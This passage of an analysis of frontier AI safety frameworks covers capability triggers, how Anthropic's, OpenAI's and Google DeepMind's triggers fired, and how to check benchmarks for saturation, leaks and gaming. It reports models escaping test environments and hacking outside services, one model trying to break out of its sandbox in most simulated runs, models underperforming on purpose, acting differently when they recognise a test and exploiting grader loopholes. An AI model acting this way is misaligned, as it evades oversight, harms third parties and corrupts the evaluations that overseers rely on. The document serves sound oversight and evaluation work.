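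The new levels allow an earlier and milder response, but they add another boundary that assessors may dispute. SaferAI judged that the company had not defined "heightened risk of severe harm" in the previous version. The new version has a glossary. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

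### How measurable the thresholds are

Most companies define their triggers with written descriptions instead of test scores. Descriptions stay useful for longer, but they are harder to check because each reader has to decide whether a model meets them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve companies in December 2025 and gave eight of them 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. A common fault was using the phrase "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. Ratings for thresholds in words were higher, but the highest, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was only 50%.

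The numbers are missing because none of the twelve companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closest to defining the severity, with a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Without that probability, an assessor can't work out how much uplift is too much.

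Adding a number doesn't fix this. Magic had one of the clearest numerical triggers of any company, yet SaferAI gave it 14% for risk analysis and evaluation, below the median of 17%. OpenAI had the highest rating, 28%, though its thresholds are mostly descriptions. These ratings cover more than the wording of thresholds, and they mainly reward companies for written commitments. SaferAI points out that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. The ratings also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

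### A cheap indicator followed by a deeper assessment

Several companies combine a score with a description. If a model reaches a preset score on a test that takes few resources to run, the company starts a deeper assessment, and the assessors decide whether the model meets the description. OpenAI calls the preset scores "indicative thresholds". It runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group can declare that a model has crossed the real threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may close the matter.

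Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during a model's early training, after that training and before deployment, and at least every six months. It then assesses models with frontier capabilities in more depth. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below the dangerous level if the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have placed definitely below that level. This avoids a fixed score, but it works only while the benchmarks can still measure a difference between the two models.

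METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies well behind the leaders, applies the idea to a whole testing programme. A company runs low-cost evaluations until its models cross a threshold of general capability, then switches to thorough ones. Magic's rule had a similar structure, but the company had not yet developed the thorough evaluations.

An indicator should have a low threshold, because a dangerous model that gets past it may never receive a closer look. In the earlier example of a year with 20 new models, 2 of them dangerous, an indicator that catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags half of the rest leads to 9 unnecessary assessments and an average of 0.1 misses. Raising the threshold might reduce the wrong flags to 20% and the catches to 75%, which would avoid 5.4 unnecessary assessments but add 0.4 misses. With the earlier losses of 1 for an unnecessary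 assessment and 50 for a miss, this change would reduce the company's loss from unnecessary assessments by 5.4 but increase its loss from misses by 20, assuming that the deeper assessment catches every dangerous model that reaches it.

This design also makes some benchmark faults less harmful. If the indicator saturates, or if its questions leak into the training data, more models go to the deeper assessment. That wastes effort but doesn't let a dangerous model through. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance remain serious because they can prevent the deeper assessment. Drafters should specify how much effort testers must put into eliciting a model's capabilities, even in the initial test, and allow assessors to begin a deeper assessment when they have other reasons for concern.

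Companies can also change the indicator. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, with enough of a buffer to last until the next assessment. The company can adjust these thresholds if AI progress speeds up. It can also update one that a model has already reached, if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Raising a threshold makes sense after a false alarm, but a company that did so after every alert would eventually have no buffer left, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A drafter could allow such changes but require the company to publish the old threshold, the new one and the evidence that the alert was false each time, so that outsiders could spot repeated increases.

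## What happened when company triggers fired

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all announced that a model had set off one of their triggers. In most of these cases, the company acted because it could no longer rule out that the model had the dangerous capability, though it had not confirmed that the model did.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below that threshold not to need them. But the model had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to have the safeguards ready for its next leading model.

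That model, Claude Opus 4, came out three months later under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. As the company explained in its announcement, it didn't have to, because the policy also required the stricter safeguards for any model not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

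The safeguards included separate AI models that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic had loosened the security target by changing a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

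Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests cleared the model, but the results were inconclusive. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that more than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised controlled trial, the company still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low. Anthropic has since promised to keep protections at least as strong as these, so the precaution has in effect become permanent.

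### OpenAI's High ratings and Google DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI's trigger first fired in much the same way. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company was adding safeguards as its models improved. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards that followed included refusing suspicious requests and flagging possibly unsafe ones for expert review. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledged that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High. OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word when it rated GPT-5 High.

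In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber attacks. By August both ratings applied to its updated GPT-5.6 models.

Google DeepMind's alerts come earlier in the process. In its 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. That August, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off a similar alert for help with weapons. An alert is a forecast that a later model may reach the critical level, so it is a false alarm only if no model does so within the period the buffer was meant to cover.

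### The "cannot rule out" standard

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are easier than the real task. Answering questions about a failed laboratory experiment, for example, is easier than carrying out the experiment. A properly set up model that fails such a test very probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Once models did well on the tests, companies therefore needed other evidence, such as a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model's help. Such a trial can take months, and Anthropic's was inconclusive.

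If a company waits for proof that its model needs stricter safeguards, it releases the model with ordinary ones. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, it applies the stricter safeguards until someone shows that they are unnecessary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how little its biology tests can now establish about whether a model has reached the High level. OpenAI uses four tests for that level, and Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, passed the indicative threshold on three. On virology problems it scored 55.8%, against a threshold of 31%. OpenAI may retire the other two tests that Astra passed, because they could be saturated. On one of these, Astra was above the 80% threshold only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score from 63% to 90%. On the fourth test, which asks models to correct errors in published laboratory methods,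 Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold, which leaves one clear pass and one clear failure. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still unsure whether a much stronger model had reached High, so it treated Astra as High "precautionarily" and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

The standard has the benefit of erring toward caution. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Acting early also gave Anthropic time to find faults in its safeguards before it was sure it needed them. By the cost-ratio rule, erring toward caution is the right choice as long as unnecessary safeguards do little harm.

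The drawback is that the trigger may fire for every later model. Stronger models are usually harder to clear, so a company that can't clear one model will rarely be able to clear the next. OpenAI has applied its High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. The rating now works as a standing requirement for the company's leading models and no longer shows which of them is more dangerous. That is tolerable when the response is a set of filters, but a pause would last until someone found a new way to clear models.

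OpenAI can still rule out the next level up. Astra reached none of the thresholds on OpenAI's four tests for Critical capability in biology. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### The Astra case

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks covers models that can attack many well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. At this level, the framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

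Astra was still in development in July 2026 when other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI used it to make its research systems more secure.

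The Astra trigger fired in early August. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. A White House official told the news site Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios added in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

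On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

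The trigger caused only part of the slowdown. In its August post, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. In September, it wrote that the two-week halt followed the incident and was used to strengthen its training systems. That halt would probably have happened without a capability trigger. The trigger did lead OpenAI to pause Astra work that broke the new security rules, and it probably helped delay the largest run.

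OpenAI needed new evidence for its final rating because models had saturated two of its older cyber tests. One ExploitBench task also supported its worry about contamination. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control of the program.

The expert assessments were more convincing. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It developed an attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

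An outside testing company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" hardened systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems reasonable given that Astra had worked almost entirely alone. OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. Its leadership decided they were sufficient for release after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation.

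### How the firings turned out

| Date | Trigger and model | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 for weapons, Claude Opus 4 | Filters on dangerous answers, tighter security | Never resolved |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | More testing and faster work on safeguards after the Pro alert | Forecasts, not findings of dangerous capability |
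| July 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology, ChatGPT agent | Refusals, expert review of flagged requests | Never resolved; later models have the same rating |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, High in cyber attacks | Safeguards strengthened at each later launch | Supported by the July 2026 incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, possible Critical in cyber attacks, Astra | Pause of insecure work, delayed release | Confirmed by OpenAI after 25 days |

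Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has withdrawn any of its trigger firings, but some may still have been false alarms. To withdraw one, a company would have to show that the model lacked the capability, and it fired the trigger because it couldn't show that. Confirming a firing is easier, at least for cyber attacks, which can be tried on a test system. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for a biological weapon. The record will therefore tend to contain confirmed and unresolved firings but very few withdrawn ones, however many were false alarms.

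Successful safeguards also make it hard to tell whether the model had the dangerous capability. If nobody uses Opus 4 to make a weapon, the model may have lacked the ability, or the filters may have stopped the people who tried. A company can be right to say that it cannot rule out a capability the model doesn't have, because the statement is about the company's evidence.

There are also too few firings to estimate how often the triggers give false alarms. Even if both cyber firings were correct, that would be weak evidence, because a trigger whose alarms are false half the time would still produce two correct alarms in a row a quarter of the time. Counting each later High rating as a separate firing wouldn't help much, since OpenAI's successive models are closely related and the same doubts apply to all of them.

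### Looking for misses

The July 2026 incident is the clearest candidate for a missed trigger. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from test environments within three weeks, all before the Astra trigger fired. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by then, and it still described its earlier models as High after the incident.

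The response may have been more at fault than the rating. The High trigger had already fired in February, but its safeguards did not cover where the harm began. OpenAI later retested its safeguards and concluded that those it used for customers would have prevented the incident, which implies that they were not fully in force during the tests that led to it.

A model's tendencies also mattered, and a capability trigger doesn't measure them. OpenAI later simulated the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident, with the safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never tried.

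Some companies had no trigger that could fire, a problem that better tests cannot fix. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI company had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Yet Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber attacks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the old policy only kept cyber capabilities under "active assessment" and that the February 2026 version removed them.

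Other misses may have gone unnoticed. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without detection when told to do so, according to its system card. None of these company documents reports that a released model later proved to be over a threshold earlier tests had ruled out. That is only slightly reassuring, because finding such a case would require someone to reassess a model the company had already cleared.

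### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and instead promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

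Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the official reason, which is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next major thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers, which he saw no way to achieve in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities.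 He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

He also doubts that a pause would have served as a warning. He expects companies to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where they can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. A company that stopped work there might seem to be raising a false alarm. By contrast, he counts the ASL-3 filters as a partial success because the goal was demanding but achievable, and the policy got many teams to work on it.

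The timing partly supports both Karnofsky and his critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, which seemed the closest to being crossed, and kept only a higher one. It also dropped the duty that came with crossing the lower threshold, which was to make a full case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk for its new leading models without waiting for the trigger.

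Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had removed significant parts of the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request such reviews.

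Williams and Freund also concede that the collective action problem is real, and they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They point out that the commitment was always conditional, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and the new reports can cover models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

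Some readers had relied on the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that in all his past writing on such commitments he expected them to work through government policy, and that he generally also discussed escape clauses.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the response must be milder. If a company can't be trusted to declare a threshold crossed when the required response is burdensome, it could let outsiders decide and keep the response as it is. Anthropic mostly chose to make the response less burdensome, and left outside judgement as a recommendation for the industry.

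Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow its work significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI held back work on Astra under its own framework. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the delay lasted weeks, the July incident had added to the pressure, and OpenAI could build the required safeguards in under a month. No company has yet had to decide whether to declare a threshold crossed when that would mean stopping for a year.

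## Checking whether a benchmark can still carry a trigger

OpenAI had to replace saturated tests while it was rating Astra. A drafter can look for such problems earlier with six checks, ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The first two require little more than published scores and a review of the questions, while the last requires people who do the work that the benchmark imitates.

### Room below the real top score

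A perfect model will not score 100% on a test whose answer key contains mistakes. If 8 of the 200 answers in a key (4%) are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 96%. A model that scores 94% is therefore about two points below the real ceiling.

The 200 questions are also only a sample of the questions the test's makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score s on n questions, the standard error is √(s × (1 − s) / n). Here it is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200), or about 1.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 3.3 points either way, so the model's underlying level could be anywhere from 90.7% to 97.3%. That range includes 96%, so the score isn't enough to tell this model from a perfect one.

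The formula also limits where a drafter can put the threshold. On this test, any threshold above about 92% is within sampling error of the ceiling. Distinguishing 94% from 96% would take more than 540 questions. A score well above the ceiling is suspicious, because a model that scores 98% must have given at least four wrong answers that the key marks as correct. It may have made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or it may have had access to the key.

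GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, closely matches the example. On the final leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, dated 1 September 2026, the top three models score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are 0.75 points apart, while the sampling error is about three points either way. The gap equals about one and a half questions, and a fraction is possible because scores can be averages over several runs.

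The share of wrong answers in the key is usually the least certain number in this calculation. If experts check 50 of the 200 questions and find two faults, their best estimate is 4%, but the true share could be from 1% to about 12%. After second reviews of a random subsample, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, needed correction. But *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

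Software can help reviewers choose which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method that flags suspicious questions for experts, who confirmed up to 84% of them as faulty across nine benchmarks. OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed, which is efficient but overlooks tests that accept wrong answers. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) analyses results from SWE-ABS, a separate project that used stricter tests to re-check accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. Reviewers should therefore sample a model's successes as well as its failures.

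### Spread between the leading models

A benchmark that leaves room for higher scores may still be unable to separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest observed score. They call it stagnated if the scores are alike but may still be far from the ceiling.

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, drawn from 61 reports by AI developers and from widely cited papers. It analyses them using 14 properties, such as age, size and whether the test data were public. Each benchmark's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks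 reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to keep very large test sets from dominating. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. If the formula used the full 500, the index would be about 0.14, which the study would class as low saturation even though all five models answer nearly every question correctly. Switching between the two formulas hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category. The index is therefore useful for deciding which benchmark to worry about first, but a rule that used it as a cut-off would also have to specify the formula.

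The index also measures only the spread of scores. LiveBench, whose questions are regularly refreshed, gets 0.99 although its best models score only around 79%. The study suggests that this is stagnation.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and scores on a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, have stayed spread out for years. These results are encouraging but don't prove that expert curation was the cause, because the groups also differed in age.

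Dong and colleagues used a more conventional test on SWE-bench Verified. In September 2024, the scores of the ten best agents (models that act through software tools) spanned 19.2 points and fell into three distinguishable groups. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Correcting the faulty verdicts reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring places in the ranking, about as many as deleting the same share of successes at random did.

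A tie like this ruins a ranking, but it harms a trigger only if the threshold is close to the tied scores. The leading agents scored between 76% and 80% when companies last reported their scores regularly. With 500 tasks, the sampling error is about 3.6 points either way, so if the threshold were 78%, chance would largely decide which of them set off a review. A threshold of 50% would still separate all ten from much weaker agents.

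Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the questions stay the same. Dong and colleagues tried this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they counted a contest as passed only if the model beat the human winner, they could separate the newest models, but 89% of the earlier ones scored zero on everything. They recommend graded credit, which records how good a solution is instead of only whether it passes. On one Terminal-Bench task, three models passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the others only 1.3 times. Drafters can use graded credit only for tasks with a natural quantity to measure, which include 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. For other tasks, they can add more questions or use a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

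### Signs of leaked questions

Existing results can show signs of a leak without a new test. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 418 sound ones. According to Dong and colleagues, the ten best agents together solve 91% of the 500 tasks, or about 455. If OpenAI's count is right, agents have passed at least 37 of the faulty tasks. Lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, and memory others. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning drew on information about that setting from the software's release notes.

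Benchmark questions get into training data in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, found that some benchmarks took their questions from the web, while quizzes, blogs and papers had copied questions from others. Outsiders rarely have the access they need to search training data for exact matches. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such searches can also miss reworded questions that still raise scores. Testers therefore mostly compare a model's scores on different questions.

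Testers can compare a model's score on the old questions with its score on newly written ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the model memorised the old questions rather than learning the skill, it should do worse on the new ones. With 200 questions in each set, a model that scores 94% on the old ones has to score about 6 points lower on the new ones before the difference exceeds sampling error. A lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder, so testers should give both sets to people or to a model that can't have seen either. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for memorisation more directly. It asked three leading models to reconstruct parts of questions that they could not work out from the meaning, using three newly generated question sets, one on machine learning and two on finance. All three models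 succeeded much less often on the new sets than on existing benchmarks.

Questions dated after a model's training offer a cleaner comparison, since nobody can train on a question that doesn't exist yet. LiveCodeBench steadily adds problems, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training ended. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check, in which testers compare several benchmarks to find a suspicious rise in scores on one of them after its release. Both checks depend on dates, and because developers often continue training after the main text collection ends, testers need the date of the last training data of any kind.

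Using recent questions doesn't keep a test useful indefinitely. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models on LiveCodeBench scored within 3.9 points of each other, which gave the benchmark a saturation index of 0.77.

The third comparison uses altered copies. Testers change a requirement in a familiar task and see whether the model adapts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two models on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops don't prove that the tasks leaked, because training on similar tasks could have the same effect and some modified tasks may be inherently harder.

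The same study found much stronger evidence of leaked questions when the researchers gave models at an early stage of training a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the test with their answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers recovered 96.3% of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When they gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of four models. The adjusted average is a lower bound on the model's ability, because it could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them.

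A contamination test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on half the questions of each benchmark and tried ten detection methods. Later reinforcement learning could hide the contamination from these methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

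### What a private test can and cannot do

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are kept secret. But only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large benefit from secrecy.

The finding would make sense even with a larger sample, because secrecy prevents leaks, which are only one cause of saturation. Models can still reach 95% on a secret test because they have mastered the subject or because developers have trained them on similar questions. A drafter should keep a test private so that leaks can't inflate the scores, but should still expect to need a harder test eventually.

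Test questions also have to stay secret from the companies the rule covers. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This isn't evidence of misuse, but a regulator that used FrontierMath for a trigger would need to base it on the problems OpenAI doesn't have. Even secret questions can leak when testers send them to a model over the company's own servers, so the agreement with the company should forbid it from keeping the questions or training on them.

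New questions give only temporary protection once they are public. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's developers limited contamination by writing its tasks from scratch and never submitting them to the software projects concerned, but the two models in the altered-copy study still did much worse when the tasks changed. A practical arrangement is to hold several private sets in reserve, use one at a time and publish each set when it retires, so that outsiders can find its mistakes. Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems show how much can go wrong in a test that few people can inspect.

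### Signs of gaming

A developer can raise a score without seeing the test questions. It can train the model on thousands of similar questions, teach it the expected answer format, or guess what the automatic grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" to distinguish it from a leak. Some of this training may teach the model a real skill, so a tester has to check whether the improvement carries over to altered copies of the benchmark and to other tests of the same ability. If the model does poorly on both, it has probably learned to do well only on the benchmark.

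A model sometimes states grading requirements that its instructions don't contain. One Terminal-Bench task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A trained musician might guess ranges like these, so this case alone is weak evidence. But the model also stated hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

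Companies also choose which results to publish. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models from seven companies and found that only a third of the results for agents could be compared with those of the same company's previous model. In the rest, the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the testing software had changed. Such changes can be justified, for example when a benchmark is contaminated, but they make it easy to leave out an unwelcome result.

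The scores that companies do publish may still be accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Mistral reported a lower score for one of its models than Epoch AI found. These differences are within the noise, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per company, in a setting where companies want high scores. A capability trigger can make them want low scores instead, so the rule should require a company to register its tests in advance and submit every completed run.

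Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more common and that models exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole raises the score, but testers can catch it by reading the records of successful runs. Dong and colleagues found two such runs among the 156 in their experiment. A model may also deliberately underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

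### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A score below the threshold means little if the same model would score above it in another setup. Grok 4 Fast's scores with and without step-by-step reasoning differed by more than 30 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists less visible causes of such differences. Testers may run different versions of a benchmark under the same name, with different instructions. On tasks that require a series of actions, the software that connects the model to its tools can greatly change results, especially for weaker models. The largest source of errors is faults in the services through which testers access models. These faults particularly affect new models, for which accurate scores matter most to a trigger.

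To check for this, testers can allow more time, more attempts and better tools until the score stops rising. They can also remove failures caused by technical faults. FrontierMath's standard setup, for example, limits a model to a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem and makes it answer once it has used 660,000. If many attempts reach that limit, the score reflects the limit as well as the model's mathematical ability. Cost matters too, since six leading agents with statistically equal scores on Terminal-Bench differed by a factor of 7.3 in how much text they typically processed per run.

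A rule can't demand unlimited testing effort, but it can require a budget at least as large as a serious attacker's, and it can require testers to also report the score at half that budget. If the score rose a lot between the half and full budgets, it would probably have kept rising with a larger one, so a result just below the threshold should count as reaching it.

### Whether the score still tracks the feared ability

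A benchmark can pass all the earlier checks and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified grades software repairs by running automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed repairs by AI agents and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. METR doesn't regard this as a basic limit on what the models can do, since agents might meet the higher standard with feedback or better elicitation. Still, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can fix 60% of real problems.

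How much this gap matters depends on the event the trigger describes. If a rule concerns AI that can replace software engineers, the benchmark overstates the ability. The gap matters less for a rule about cyber attacks, because an attacker needs code that works once, whether or not a maintainer would accept it. A validity check should therefore compare the score with the event the rule concerns. For example, experts could attempt a few realistic tasks with each model, and the drafter could check whether higher-scoring models also do better on those tasks.

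OpenAI's search for a replacement for SWE-bench Verified shows how difficult it is to get a valid test. SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of an older collection. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from that collection, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes an outsider's audit of all the tasks, which found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

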